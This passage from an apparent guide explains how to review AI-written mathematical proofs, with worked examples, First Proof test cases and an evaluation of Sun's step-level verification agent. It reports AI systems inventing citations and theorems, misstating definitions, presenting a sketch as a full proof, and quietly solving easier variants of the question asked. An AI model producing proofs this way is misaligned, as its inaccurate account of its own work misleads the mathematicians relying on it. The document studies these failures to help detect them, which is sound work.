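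Simple arrows do not show whether the author uses premises together or separately. If arrows run from $A$ and from $B$ to $C$, the author may need both $A$ and $B$ to prove $C$, so that a mistake in $A$ breaks the proof. But the author may instead have given two separate proofs, and then $C$ survives the mistake. Park therefore records which premises the author uses together. For the same reason, *From Sorry to QED* (2026), which deals with incomplete proofs in Lean, joins the premises of each step into a single arrow with several tails. Its diagrams also put a dashed border around any statement that still lacks a proof. A reviewer can do the same on paper and start the reconstruction with the dashed nodes that support the most later steps.

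If the arrows form a loop, the author may have used a statement to help prove itself, but some loops are harmless. For example, to show that three conditions are equivalent, authors often prove that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first. Here the reviewer should treat each implication, rather than each condition, as a node, which removes the loop.

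The graph also may not reveal a circular argument if the author assumes the conclusion in different words. A June problem about Möbius bands, which are strips with a half twist, required a lower bound on a band's length-to-width ratio. One system cited a theorem by Richard Schwartz of Brown University as though it covered every band in a broad class. The referees found that the theorem didn't apply to the bands in the problem, and that the broader version was essentially the statement the system had to prove. In a graph, the citation would look like an ordinary arrow from a published theorem.

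### Quantifiers and the order of choices

The following argument is false, but its framework is correct and its graph has no loops.

**Claim.** Let $f_1,f_2,\dots$ be continuous functions on $[0,1]$, and suppose that for every $x$ in $[0,1]$ the values $f_n(x)$ approach $f(x)$ as $n$ grows. Then $f$ is continuous.

**"Proof".** Let $x$ be a point in $[0,1]$ and let $\varepsilon>0$. Since the functions converge to $f$, choose $N$ so that $f_N$ differs from $f$ by less than $\varepsilon/3$. Since $f_N$ is continuous, there is a $\delta>0$ such that $|f_N(x)-f_N(y)|<\varepsilon/3$ for every $y$ in $[0,1]$ within $\delta$ of $x$. For every such $y$,

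$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le|f(x)-f_N(x)|+|f_N(x)-f_N(y)|+|f_N(y)-f(y)|<\varepsilon,$$

so $f$ is continuous at $x$.

The problem is the choice of $N$. The premise says that for every point $y$ there is an $N$ that brings $f_N(y)$ within $\varepsilon/3$ of $f(y)$. The proof needs an $N$ that does this for every $y$ at once:

$$\text{premise: }\ \forall y\ \exists N\quad |f_N(y)-f(y)|<\tfrac{\varepsilon}{3},\qquad\quad \text{needed: }\ \exists N\ \forall y\quad |f_N(y)-f(y)|<\tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}.$$

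Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there exists". The change is hard to see in the words "$f_N$ differs from $f$ by less than $\varepsilon/3$" because they don't mention a point.

A reviewer can test the step with $f_n(x)=x^n$ on $[0,1]$. As $n$ grows, $x^n$ shrinks towards 0 for $x$ below 1 but stays at 1 for $x=1$, so the limit $f$ is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1, and is not continuous. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the proof requires $f_N$ to be within 0.1 of $f$. The first power below 0.1 is $n=22$ at $x=0.9$, $n=230$ at $x=0.99$, and $n=2{,}302$ at $x=0.999$. No single $N$ works for every $x$ below 1, because $x^N$ is greater than 0.1 whenever $0.1^{1/N}<x<1$.

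Choosing a different $N$ for each $y$ would not repair the proof. In the proof, $x$ and $\varepsilon$ come first, then $N$, then $\delta$, and finally the points $y$ within $\delta$ of $x$. Since $\delta$ comes from the continuity of $f_N$, it depends on $N$. If $N$ depended on $y$, then $\delta$ would too, but $\delta$ must be fixed before $y$ because it determines how close $y$ must be to $x$.

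Reversing the quantifiers is sometimes legitimate. If $y$ ranged over only finitely many points, and at each point every $f_n$ with $n \ge N$ were close enough, the author could take the largest of the $N$'s. If the premise said that one $N$ works for all points (*uniform convergence*), the argument would correctly prove a standard theorem. So the reviewer should ask what justifies the reversal before rejecting the proof. Reviewers can miss a reversal behind phrases such as "for sufficiently large $n$" or "for some constant $C$" unless they ask each time what the number is allowed to depend on.

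AI systems made this kind of mistake in their answers to Question 2 in February. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asked whether one function $W$ works for every object $\pi$ in a certain family. In some attempts, the model constructed a $W$ that depended on $\pi$, which solves a much easier problem with a well-known answer. Nelson reports that only some of these attempts included a note that they solved a weaker problem.

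### From the pieces to the theorem

To check a proof by cases, the reviewer lists the cases and looks for anything they leave out. In the tests on Question 4, for example, only one attempt dealt with polynomials of every degree from 4 upwards.

A proof can cover every case and still get one wrong. One June problem concerned an inequality that depends on a number $p$ between 0 and 1. A system correctly handled $p=\tfrac12$, $p=1$ and every other value above $\tfrac13$. Its argument for the remaining values apparently depended on two lemmas, which it attributed to published papers. Neither lemma seems to appear in those papers, and the referees found a counterexample to one. The structural check would have shown only that the answer depended on these two lemmas, so the conceptual check should begin with them.

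The last step is to set the proofs of the lemmas aside and try to derive the theorem from their statements. This is particularly useful when the author proves something near each point and then claims it for the whole object. For instance, the angle can be measured continuously on any short arc of a circle, but not on the whole circle, because it would have to increase by 360 degrees on one trip round and also return to its starting value. To extend the result from short arcs to the whole circle, the author would also need the measurements to agree wherever the arcs overlap.

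Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University found a similar gap in answers to his own question, Question 8. It concerns surfaces in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, each satisfying a geometric condition called *Lagrangian*. If exactly four faces meet at every corner, can the surface always be smoothed while remaining Lagrangian? The best two answers correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as the human proof. They then tried to combine these local smoothings into one for the whole surface.

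Abouzaid could tell there had to be a gap before he knew where it was. Both answers used a change of coordinates near each corner and each edge to bring the surface into a standard position, with no discussion of whether these changes were compatible. In one answer, he found the error only after reading carefully. It was the claim that one can choose regions around the edges that don't overlap the regions around the corners, which is impossible because each edge ends at a corner. In the other answer, the smoothing near the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applied.

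Abouzaid says that both answers can be repaired with a lot of calculation, so the gap means that the proofs were incomplete, not that their conclusion was false. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's automated checks can't find this kind of gap because there is no suspicious citation or phrase to look for, so the reviewer has to notice that a statement is missing.

Deriving the theorem from the lemmas is safer than relying on the author's summary. A referee for another June answer found the mathematics correct but called the overview in the middle of the text misleading at best and possibly false.

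### Asking for a checkable text

A reviewer can often ask the AI system for a better version of its proof before starting to check it. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), a guide for young mathematicians, Pavel Etingof of MIT recommends asking for a detailed solution with lemmas, examples and possible points of failure. He also suggests having the model repeat the question back, and asking for a worked example separately from the general case, since an example is easier to check.

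Having the model restate the question takes little effort but offers limited protection. Abouzaid and colleagues chose only February questions that the systems could restate in their own words, but in later tests on Question 3, systems still changed the polynomials. The reviewer therefore has to compare the question with the finished proof as well as with the model's restatement.

Asking for lemmas doesn't guarantee that they will be well supported either. In June, OpenAI prompted ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to write careful lemmas and theorem statements, and to give a complete proof or careful citation for every intermediate claim. The referees praised the exposition of one of its answers as the best of the four for that problem, but they found missing or incorrect references in its answers to eight of the ten problems.

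The reviewer can ask for a stricter format. Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues (2026), in *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions*, tell the model to write each step as a set of premises and a single conclusion. Every premise must come from the problem statement, from an earlier step, or from a well-known or obvious fact:

$$\text{known facts}\ \wedge\ \text{given premises}\ \wedge\ \text{earlier conclusions}\ \rightarrow\ \text{new conclusion}.$$

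Here $\wedge$ means "and". This format makes the dependency graph almost automatic to build, and the reviewer can use the list of "known facts" directly in the conceptual check. However, Sazonova and colleagues found that when they considered each step separately, they sometimes lost information from the original problem, such as the fact that an unknown quantity had to be a whole number. They had the model list the variables and their types in advance, but this didn't always help. Their pipeline can't handle geometry or most higher mathematics, and their main test used 150 relatively simple problems, so it is unclear how well the format would work for research proofs.

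Lamport's *structured proofs* suit longer arguments better. Each numbered step has its own proof, which the author can divide into further numbered steps, so a reader can follow the top level and open up only the steps they doubt. In this format, the false proof about limits becomes:

1. It suffices to assume that $x$ is in $[0,1]$ and $\varepsilon>0$, and to find a $\delta>0$ such that $|f(x)-f(y)|<\varepsilon$ for every $y$ in $[0,1]$ within $\delta$ of $x$. *Proof:* by the definition of continuity.
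2. There is an $N$ such that $|f_N(y)-f(y)|<\varepsilon/3$ for every $y$ in $[0,1]$. *Proof:* by the premise that $f_n(y)$ approaches $f(y)$ for every $y$.
3. There is a $\delta>0$ such that $|f_N(x)-f_N(y)|<\varepsilon/3$ for every $y$ in $[0,1]$ within $\delta$ of $x$. *Proof:* by the continuity of $f_N$.
4. Q.E.D. *Proof:* by steps 1, 2 and 3 and the inequality for $|f(x)-f(y)|$.

Now the reversal is visible in step 2, because the author has to state exactly what $N$ does and which premise provides it.

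Corneli, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument*, object to structured proofs on the grounds that mathematicians don't usually construct proofs as strict hierarchies. They cite a referee, quoted by Lamport himself, who found one of his structured proofs very tedious, but they also note Lamport's view that the format helps to expose errors. Tedium matters less in a reviewer's working notes than in a published paper, though it still takes up time. A model may also change the argument when it restructures a proof, so the new version needs its own check even if the old one has been checked.

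Software can draft the graph from a written proof. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns the proof into a graph of lemmas, and a later stage translates the lemmas into Lean. The graph must have no loops, so if the original argument is circular, the model could leave out an arrow and the circularity would be hidden. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) reports that its method recovered 19 of the 22 arrows in one test proof, and describes the method as only an approximation. This is good enough for a first draft, but a missing arrow could be the one that completes a loop.

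The reviewer can also ask the model to explain the steps that look weak. However, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) points out that only an expert would know which steps to ask about in problems as hard as the February questions, which the paper's AI system attempted without human help.

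## Reconstructing the key steps

After the structural check, the reviewer knows which statements the conclusion depends on. Few reviewers have time to rebuild every step of a long proof, so they must choose which steps to rebuild and how thoroughly.

### Choosing the steps

A good place to start is the line where the author overcomes whatever makes the problem hard. For example, Question 7 of First Proof's February round concerns a group containing an element $\gamma$ of order 2, and asks whether this group can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold (a higher-dimensional analogue of a surface) without boundary. The manifold's universal cover $X$, the space formed by unwrapping all its loops, must have no holes detectable with rational coefficients. The element $\gamma$ acts on $X$ as a symmetry that moves every point, and applying it twice returns every point to its place. If $X$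 also had no holes modulo 2, a classical theorem would rule out such a symmetry. But $X$ may have holes modulo 2 that rational coefficients miss, so an author who answers "no" has to find another reason.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) examines an answer to this question, labeled 7A, by the AI system Aletheia. Much of the answer is correct topology, but it handles the difficulty in a single sentence, which claims that a number called the Euler characteristic always doubles when one space covers another twice. This is false for spaces like $X$. A reviewer who had asked where the proof deals with rational coefficients would have gone straight to that sentence.

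Steps described with words such as "standard", "clearly" or "direct" are also worth reconstructing. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) answers "yes" to the same question and justifies one of the main claims it has left to prove by citing a "standard" chain of theorems about surgery, a technique for modifying manifolds. Experts have accepted a different Aletheia proof, 7B, which implies "no" by deriving a contradiction. If the experts are right, some step of the "yes" argument must fail, and the chain of surgery theorems is an obvious place to look.

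Words such as "direct" can also be harmless. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results from an internal OpenAI model. One chapter of the collection calls an optimisation "direct" and doesn't show the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as an expository omission, a missing derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim. In another chapter, one reviewer found several passages of analysis too compressed to check, and Sienicki and Sienicki describe the verification there as incomplete. A reviewer has to try to fill in a missing step before knowing whether it is an expository omission or leaves the verification incomplete.

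Constants, signs and exponents deserve attention because a small slip can reverse a conclusion. The slip may also be in the reviewer's copy. When Sienicki and Sienicki audited a chapter on quantum games, they thought an inequality pointed the wrong way. The manuscript had $\mathbb{P}(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D)$, the probability that an event fails, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which changed the formula to the probability that the event succeeds. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula, and they withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

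### Sub-proofs, special cases and counterexamples

The most reliable way to rebuild a step is to write a full sub-proof. Aletheia's 7A, for instance, uses the formula

$$\chi(Y)=\tfrac12\bigl(\chi(X)+L\bigr),$$

where $Y$ is the space obtained from $X$ by treating each point and its image under $\gamma$ as one point. Topologists attach to $X$ a list of vector spaces, its cohomology groups. The Euler characteristic $\chi(X)$ is the alternating sum of their dimensions, and $L$ is the same sum with the trace of $\gamma$ in place of each dimension. (7A uses a version of cohomology suited to infinite spaces, but the algebra is the same.)

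Since applying $\gamma$ twice changes nothing, each vector space splits into a part of dimension $p$ that $\gamma$ fixes and a part of dimension $q$ that it negates. The dimension is therefore $p+q$, and the trace of $\gamma$ is $p-q$. By a standard theorem, the corresponding vector space for $Y$ has dimension $p$, which is half the sum of $p+q$ and $p-q$. Taking alternating sums gives the formula, so this step holds.

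The false sentence then states that $\chi(X)=2\chi(Y)$ because $X$ covers $Y$ twice. A reviewer can't find the error by testing this rule on a finite shape. For example, the ordinary sphere covers the projective plane twice, and their Euler characteristics are 2 and 1, as the rule requires. The rule holds for every finite shape because the Euler characteristic is then the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on, and a double cover has two copies of each piece. But $X$ has infinitely many pieces, and a special case is a useful test only if it shares the feature that makes the problem hard.

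That suggests looking for a counterexample among infinite spaces. The infinite-dimensional sphere covers infinite-dimensional projective space twice, but with rational coefficients both have Euler characteristic 1, so the Euler characteristic doesn't double. This example shows that counting pieces no longer justifies the rule and that the author needs another argument. It doesn't refute the sentence in 7A, which concerns finite-dimensional spaces.

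A counterexample to the exact statement shows that it is false, but failing to find one doesn't prove it true. How much a failed search counts as evidence depends on how well the reviewer knows where such statements tend to fail. Most reviewers will combine these methods. The professors Weber studied seldom wrote full sub-proofs, but they were reading arguments that a well-trained student could have written. A research referee has good reason to be stricter about a step that the whole conclusion depends on.

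### Recomputing a constant

A reviewer can also calculate a number in the proof independently and see whether it agrees. The first chapter of OpenAI's collection is about sphere packing, which asks what fraction of $d$-dimensional space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Mathematicians can prove upper limits on this fraction with a method called the Cohn–Elkies linear program. OpenAI claims to determine exactly how fast the best limit from this method shrinks as $d$ grows. It shrinks like $2^{-\alpha d}$, where

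$$\alpha=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{2\pi}{e}\approx 0.6044.$$

The previous best exponent, from 1978, was about 0.5991.

One of the assessments that Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed recovers $\alpha$ by an independent calculation. The last part of the derivation is short enough to do by hand. Most of the chapter is about showing that a certain radius is close to $\sqrt d/\pi$ when $d$ is large. If $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the limit on the density is then roughly

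$$\frac{v_d}{2^d}\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\pi}\right)^d.$$

By Stirling's formula, an approximation for factorials, the $d$-th root of $v_d$ is close to $\sqrt{2\pi e/d}$. The $d$-th root of the whole expression is therefore close to

$$\frac12\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2\pi e}{d}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{\pi}=\sqrt{\frac{e}{2\pi}}\approx 0.6577,$$

and $\sqrt{e/(2\pi)}=2^{-\alpha}$. The calculation is worth doing because the improvement over 1978 is so small. An error of 0.4% in the factor $1/\pi$ would be enough to cancel it.

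OpenAI's formula for the exponent $\alpha$ can also be checked against outside work. In *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (2020), Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues estimated the exponent numerically as 0.6044. They also estimated a related constant $\Lambda$ as 9.869 and guessed that it is exactly $\pi^2$. The two constants satisfy $\Lambda=e\pi\,2^{2\alpha-1}$, and substituting $\Lambda=\pi^2$ gives OpenAI's formula.

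These calculations confirm little of the proof. The first shows that the exponent follows from the radius, but the radius is the hard part. The second shows that the result is plausible, but OpenAI's chapter cites the 2020 conjecture as its target, so a flawed proof written to reach it would end with the same number. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly caution that the reviewers did not reconstruct the whole analytic core or derive all the dense estimates line by line. OpenAI also published Lean proofs of its main results, which are a separate kind of evidence.

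A reviewer can learn more by recalculating at the point where $1/\pi$ enters the argument. To show that the radius can't be smaller than about $\sqrt d/\pi$, the chapter proves that certain functions have exponentially little of their mass within distance $c\sqrt d$ of the origin whenever $c<1/\pi$. The argument works if $\log(2\pi c^2)+J$ is negative, where $J$ can be brought as close as needed to

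$$-\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\pi}{4}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\pi u}{2}\right)\int_0^1\log\sqrt{x^2+u^2}\;dx\,du=\log\frac{\pi}{2}\approx 0.4516.$$

A few lines of code can evaluate this integral numerically. The sum is then close to $\log(\pi^2c^2)$, which is negative exactly when $c<1/\pi$. This tests a step that the final conversion assumes, but not the estimates that reduce the problem to this integral or the separate construction that shows the radius need not be larger.

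### Sun's step-level method

Sun, an independent researcher, turned reconstruction into a procedure for an AI agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent splits the proof into steps that each make at most one new assertion. For each step, it tries to derive the same assertion by the same route in more detail. If it can't, the step may contain a gap or an error. The agent must not substitute a different proof, since that could show that an assertion is true without showing that the author had justified it.

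The derivation of assertion $a_i$ has to come from three sets of statements:

- $\Gamma_i$, the *local context*, contains statements from the proof itself, such as earlier results and assumptions that still apply at this point. Some may be implicit.
- $\Sigma_i$, the *outside knowledge*, contains non-trivial facts from the literature or from what specialists agree on.
- $T_i$, the *background theory*, contains routine logic and algebra that a mathematician would normally skip.

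Sun writes the requirement as

$$\Gamma_i\cup\Sigma_i\vdash_{T_i}a_i,$$

which means that the assertion follows from the first two sets with the help of the third.

Sun illustrates this with the usual proof that $\sqrt2$ is irrational. One step goes from $a^2$ being even to $a$ being even. The local context contains the fact that $a^2$ is even and the implicit fact that $a$ is an integer. The outside knowledge is the theorem that an integer with an even square is itself even. A later step substitutes $a=2k$ into $2b^2=a^2$ to get $2b^2=4k^2$, which takes only the two equations and some arithmetic, with no outside knowledge.

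Sorting the statements like this is useful because the agent must treat outside knowledge more strictly than the rest. It must state each outside fact exactly as the proof uses it, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why the fact applies. In 7A, for example, the claim about doubling goes into $\Sigma_i$, separate from the correct statements around it, and the agent then has to find support for that general claim. A human reviewer can keep the same three lists on paper for the key steps, though doing so for every line would be tedious.

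Every step starts as *open* and can become *verified* or *flawed*. The agent marks a step as verified only if the derivation is complete and every outside fact has support. To mark it as flawed, the agent has to produce an explicit *witness*, such as a false statement, an invalid inference, a contradiction with something it has already verified, or a theorem applied where its conditions don't hold. Failing to prove a step is not a witness, so the step stays open. If a step makes several claims at once, the agent can split it.

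When a step is marked flawed, the agent rereads the definitions and sources to check whether the witness refutes the step as written. If the problem is only wording or an unstated convention, the agent marks the step open again.

The process has three stopping rules:

1. If every step is verified, the agent accepts the proof. When the text contains several proofs, one fully verified proof is enough.
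2. If the second look confirms a flaw, the agent rejects the proof.
3. If the agent resumes work five times in a row without verifying or splitting an open step, it rejects the proof.

The last two rules give the same verdict whether the agent has found an error or has left a step open because it ran out of ideas. A human reviewer who borrows the method should report these outcomes separately, so that the author knows whether the step is wrong or may only need a better explanation.

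Sun describes one run on the valid proof 7B in detail. Many steps were open, but after the agent split a coarse one, it found that the remaining open steps all depended on two claims from K-theory, a branch of topology. Counting open steps would therefore have made the proof look much less complete than it was. The agent then marked a step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict it. On a second look, it noticed that the theorem concerned a different construction and marked the step as open again. It later found support for both claims and accepted the proof.

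### The test on 21 proofs

Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written answers to First Proof's February questions. Eleven were valid, nine by Aletheia and two by OpenAI. Ten were invalid, including eight that Sun chose because First Proof's mathematicians had described clear errors in them. To succeed on an invalid proof, a system had to reject it and point to a faulty step. Sun ran the agent and three simpler methods three times each, all on GPT-5.4.

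| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct overall (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global reading, standard prompt | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| One global reading, strict prompt | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence, without the three sets | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over the three runs. The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs, while the global readings accepted about two of them. False acceptance is usually the more harmful error, and Sun designed the agent to avoid it. But the agent also rejected three valid proofs, and overall it did no better than the sentence-by-sentence method. The results support detailed reading more strongly than they support the three sets.

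On the invalid proofs, the agent's entire advantage over the sentence-by-sentence method comes from 7A, which all three simpler methods accepted. Sun therefore tested 7A further. The original text contains a second proof that depends on the first, so Sun kept only the first, added an assumption about the group that the text had left unstated, and ran the agent on the result ten times. The agent rejected the proof nine times and once marked the false step as verified without examining it carefully.

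Even when the agent rejected the proof, its reason was sometimes bad. It correctly pointed out that the doubling claim contradicts earlier statements. Those statements imply that $\chi(X)$ is 1 or $-1$, and neither is twice a whole number. But 7A is a proof by contradiction, so it is supposed to reach an impossible conclusion. As Sun acknowledges, the contradiction is no reason to reject the step. A valid objection has to show that the doubling rule is unjustified or false in general, whatever the proof assumes about $X$.

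### When the author leaves a convention unstated

The agent rejected 7B in all three runs of the main test because it lacked a convention that specialists use. The group in Question 7 is a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a type of continuous symmetry group. A group is *linear* if its elements can be represented faithfully by matrices. Specialists on this question assume that the Lie group is linear without saying so, and the proof depends on this property. The general definition of a semisimple Lie group doesn't require linearity. The agent applied that definition, so it did not add linearity to the local context and couldn't complete the derivation.

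When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent accepted 7B. The sketch makes this weaker evidence of the agent's ability, because a reviewer doesn't normally have a correct solution to compare with.

The other two false rejections, of proofs 10A and 10B, have a similar cause. Question 10 describes a matrix as *positive semi-definite*, and the proofs divide by its diagonal entries. The definition allows zeros there, as in

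$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the agent objected. Experts assume that the matrices that arise in this application have positive diagonal entries.

Sun calls such objections pedantic, though they are correct about the text. In both cases the proof needs an assumption that its author didn't write down. The useful response is to add the assumption to the local context, finish the check, and report that the proof is correct under that assumption, which is that the group is linear in one case and that the diagonal entries are positive in the other. Somebody who knows the field can then say whether readers would take this for granted. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) notes that fields have different conventions and tolerate different amounts of implicit information, so the answer varies between them. Other strict checkers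 also reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026), for example, reports that its system marked 11 of 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error.

### How much the test supports

Ten invalid proofs are too few to establish a low rate of false acceptance. Even if they were a random sample, a method that misses a quarter of all flawed proofs would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. They weren't random, because Sun chose most of them for clear errors that experts had described, which are presumably easier to find than the subtle gaps a referee worries about. Several of the valid proofs also come in pairs that answer the same question, so they aren't fully independent tests.

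Sun designed the method, chose the proofs, wrote the prompts and reported the results alone. The paper also describes the simpler methods inconsistently. The introduction says that the standard reading overlooked the missing assumption in 7B, but the results section says that the simpler methods marked 7B as flawed. For OpenAI's two valid proofs, Sun relies on a consensus in online discussions, which is a weaker standard than formal review.

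The questions, the proofs and the experts' comments were all public, so a model could have seen them in training. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but this can't detect what a model had already learned in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when asked once to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Google had tuned it on First Proof material, which is possible, though the same doubt applies to a lesser degree to GPT-5.4. If there was no leak, a single well-chosen prompt to Gemini gave better results than the whole procedure.

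The first abstract says that the comparison "demonstrates" that Sun's constraints are indispensable. The abstract of a later version at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, says only that it "suggests" this. The later abstract gives no counts, so readers can't tell from it whether the results changed. Even "suggests" seems strong, since the sentence-by-sentence method also judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly.

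A larger test would take a lot of expert time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human labour to build a benchmark for checking individual steps in answers to difficult mathematical problems.

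## Checking the use of concepts

After rebuilding the key steps, the reviewer has a list of facts that the author took from elsewhere without proving. The conceptual check starts from this list.

Take again the false claim that continuous functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ on $[0,1]$ that converge at every point have a continuous limit $f$. The earlier "proof" reversed two quantifiers, but a second author might cite a theorem instead:

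**"Proof".** Each $f_n$ is continuous, and the sequence converges to $f$. By the uniform limit theorem, the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. Hence $f$ is continuous.

The uniform limit theorem is real, and students usually meet it in a first analysis course. Once the reader grants the citation, the conclusion follows, so the structural check has nothing to object to. The fault is in the meaning of "converges". In the theorem, it means uniform convergence, so the largest gap between $f_n$ and $f$ on the whole interval has to shrink to zero:

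$$\sup_{0\le x\le 1}|f_n(x)-f(x)|\to 0.$$

In the claim, the term means only that the gap shrinks at each point separately. The proof uses the same term for the theorem's stronger condition, so a reviewer who doesn't know the theorem has to look the theorem up to see the difference.

Six steps help to find faults of this kind. The reviewer should start with the facts that support the most key steps.

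1. Write the definition that the author uses for each concept next to the accepted one.
2. Find the source of each cited theorem and copy out its exact statement.
3. Match every hypothesis of the theorem to a line of the proof that supplies it.
4. Test the claim on boundary examples, where a hypothesis only just holds or only just fails.
5. Find out which conventions the field leaves unstated.
6. Ask whether the author may assume the result here, and whether it already contains what the author has to prove.

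For the second "proof", matching the hypotheses is enough:

| The uniform limit theorem requires | Where the proof supplies it |
|---|---|
| Each $f_n$ is continuous | A premise of the claim |
| The largest gap between $f_n$ and $f$ shrinks to zero | Nowhere |

The earlier example $f_n(x)=x^n$ shows that the author can't supply what is missing, since the largest gap between $f_n$ and its limit $f$ is 1 for every $n$. On the shorter interval $[0,0.9]$, the largest gap is $0.9^n$, which shrinks to zero, so the theorem applies and $f$ is continuous there. The citation fails only because of the points near 1, so the author could repair the statement by restricting it to an interval that excludes them.

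### Definitions

An early ChatGPT error shows that a model can misapply even a familiar definition. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked for a function that is continuous at exactly one point, offered $x^2$ with the value at 0 changed to 1. ChatGPT claimed that this function is continuous only at 0, but it is continuous everywhere except at 0. (A correct answer is the function equal to $x$ at every rational number and to 0 at every other number.) The paper suggests that models tend to answer a more common variant of a question, in this case one about a function that is *discontinuous* at one point. GPT-4 could answer the original question later that year.

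Systems in 2026 made similar mistakes with rarer concepts. One June problem from First Proof was to prove that certain algebras of operators are "properly proximal". According to the referees' reports that Abouzaid and colleagues summarise, one system invented a plainly wrong definition of this property and supported it with a paper that appeared before anyone had defined the property for such algebras in general. A reviewer can compare the two dates in a minute and then stop, because everything after the definition is about a different property.

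A missing definition is less serious if the reviewer can supply it. In June, another system used "admissible" throughout an answer without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, and the proof was correct on that reading. A reviewer who supplies a definition should state it in the report, because the verdict depends on it.

It also helps to ask what kind of object each symbol stands for. One answer involved evaluating a "ring at a vector space". A ring is a system of things that one can add and multiply. It doesn't take an input, so the phrase has no meaning until the author defines it.

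### Cited theorems

Abouzaid and colleagues list citations that are wrong, invented or don't support the claim in 12 of the 39 June answers. Their list omits at least one more, which their summary of Problem 4 describes. How much a bad citation matters depends on what the source actually contains.

The mildest error is citing the wrong source for a true fact. An answer about Möbius bands credited a smooth construction to Michael Sadowsky, but his construction is less smooth than the answer claimed. Halpern and Weaver published a suitable one in 1977, so the author only has to change the reference. The referees did not lower the answer's rating for this error.

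In an answer to Problem 8, the system presented an important claim as a known fact and cited two papers. One proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the claim is probably true but that proving it would take substantial work. A reviewer who checked only that the papers exist and are about the right subject would have missed that neither proves the claim.

A small change in a theorem's wording can hide a large change in its content. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process has at most one *invariant* law, a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. One system cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, but it holds only for *almost every* starting point, which allows exceptions that have probability zero under the invariant law in question. A second invariant law could assign all its probability to those exceptions, so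 a proof of uniqueness has to account for them. The system had called the stronger statement the "key point". According to the editors' summary, a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate, but a reviewer who copies out the theorem word for word can at least compare "almost everywhere" with "everywhere".

A proof can also cite as known a result that would settle an open problem. The reviewer should doubt such a result first. For example, an answer to Problem 3 depended on a comparison lemma that its sources don't contain. The referees noted that replacing the lemma's strict inequality with a non-strict one would give a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open.

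### Boundary examples and conventions

A good boundary example is often the simplest object that fails one of the theorem's hypotheses. The Lefschetz fixed-point theorem, for instance, attaches a number to each continuous map from a space to itself. If the space is compact and reasonably well behaved and the number is non-zero, the map fixes some point. Two AI answers to Question 7 in February relied on a version for spaces that aren't compact. Weinberger refuted that version with the real line, about the simplest such space. The map $x\mapsto x+1$ moves every point, yet its number, in the sense the answers used, is $-1$.

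A convention can make a proof correct or incorrect, even if it is unstated. For example, one answer to Question 7 was acceptable because specialists usually assume that the group is linear. But the reviewer has to apply the same convention to the statement being proved. In a text on spaces of functions, "$f_n$ converges to $f$" may mean that the largest gap between $f_n$ and $f$ shrinks to zero. With that convention, the second "proof" about limits is correct, but it proves the uniform limit theorem rather than the claim about convergence at each point.

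### Results the author may not assume

Suppose the second author restricts the claim to functions that decrease as $n$ grows, as $x^n$ does, and cites *Dini's theorem*. This theorem says that if continuous functions on $[0,1]$ decrease at every point to a continuous limit, then the largest gap between the functions and the limit shrinks to zero. The author concludes that the convergence is uniform and applies the uniform limit theorem to show that the limit is continuous. Both theorems are real, but the argument is circular because Dini's theorem already assumes that the limit is continuous. The author didn't write down that hypothesis, so the reviewer sees the circularity only after copying out the theorem in full.

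A June answer to Problem 4 did something similar with an invented theorem. The problem, by Larry Guth of MIT, concerned maps between four-dimensional boxes. One system stated a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. The paper contains no such statement. Checking the logical structure also gives reason for suspicion, because the answer derives the result almost immediately from the citation. If one citation settles a research problem, either the problem was already solved or the citation is wrong, so the reviewer should check the source first.

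A proof may not be able to rely on a result even if the result is true. Scientific American reports that one AI answer to Question 1 reached the right conclusion by quoting Hairer's sketch, which was still in an archived copy of his website. The answer called the sketch a detailed proof. Anyone who opened it would have seen that it wasn't, so checking the source catches this error as well.

### Question 1: a fact from the wrong dimension

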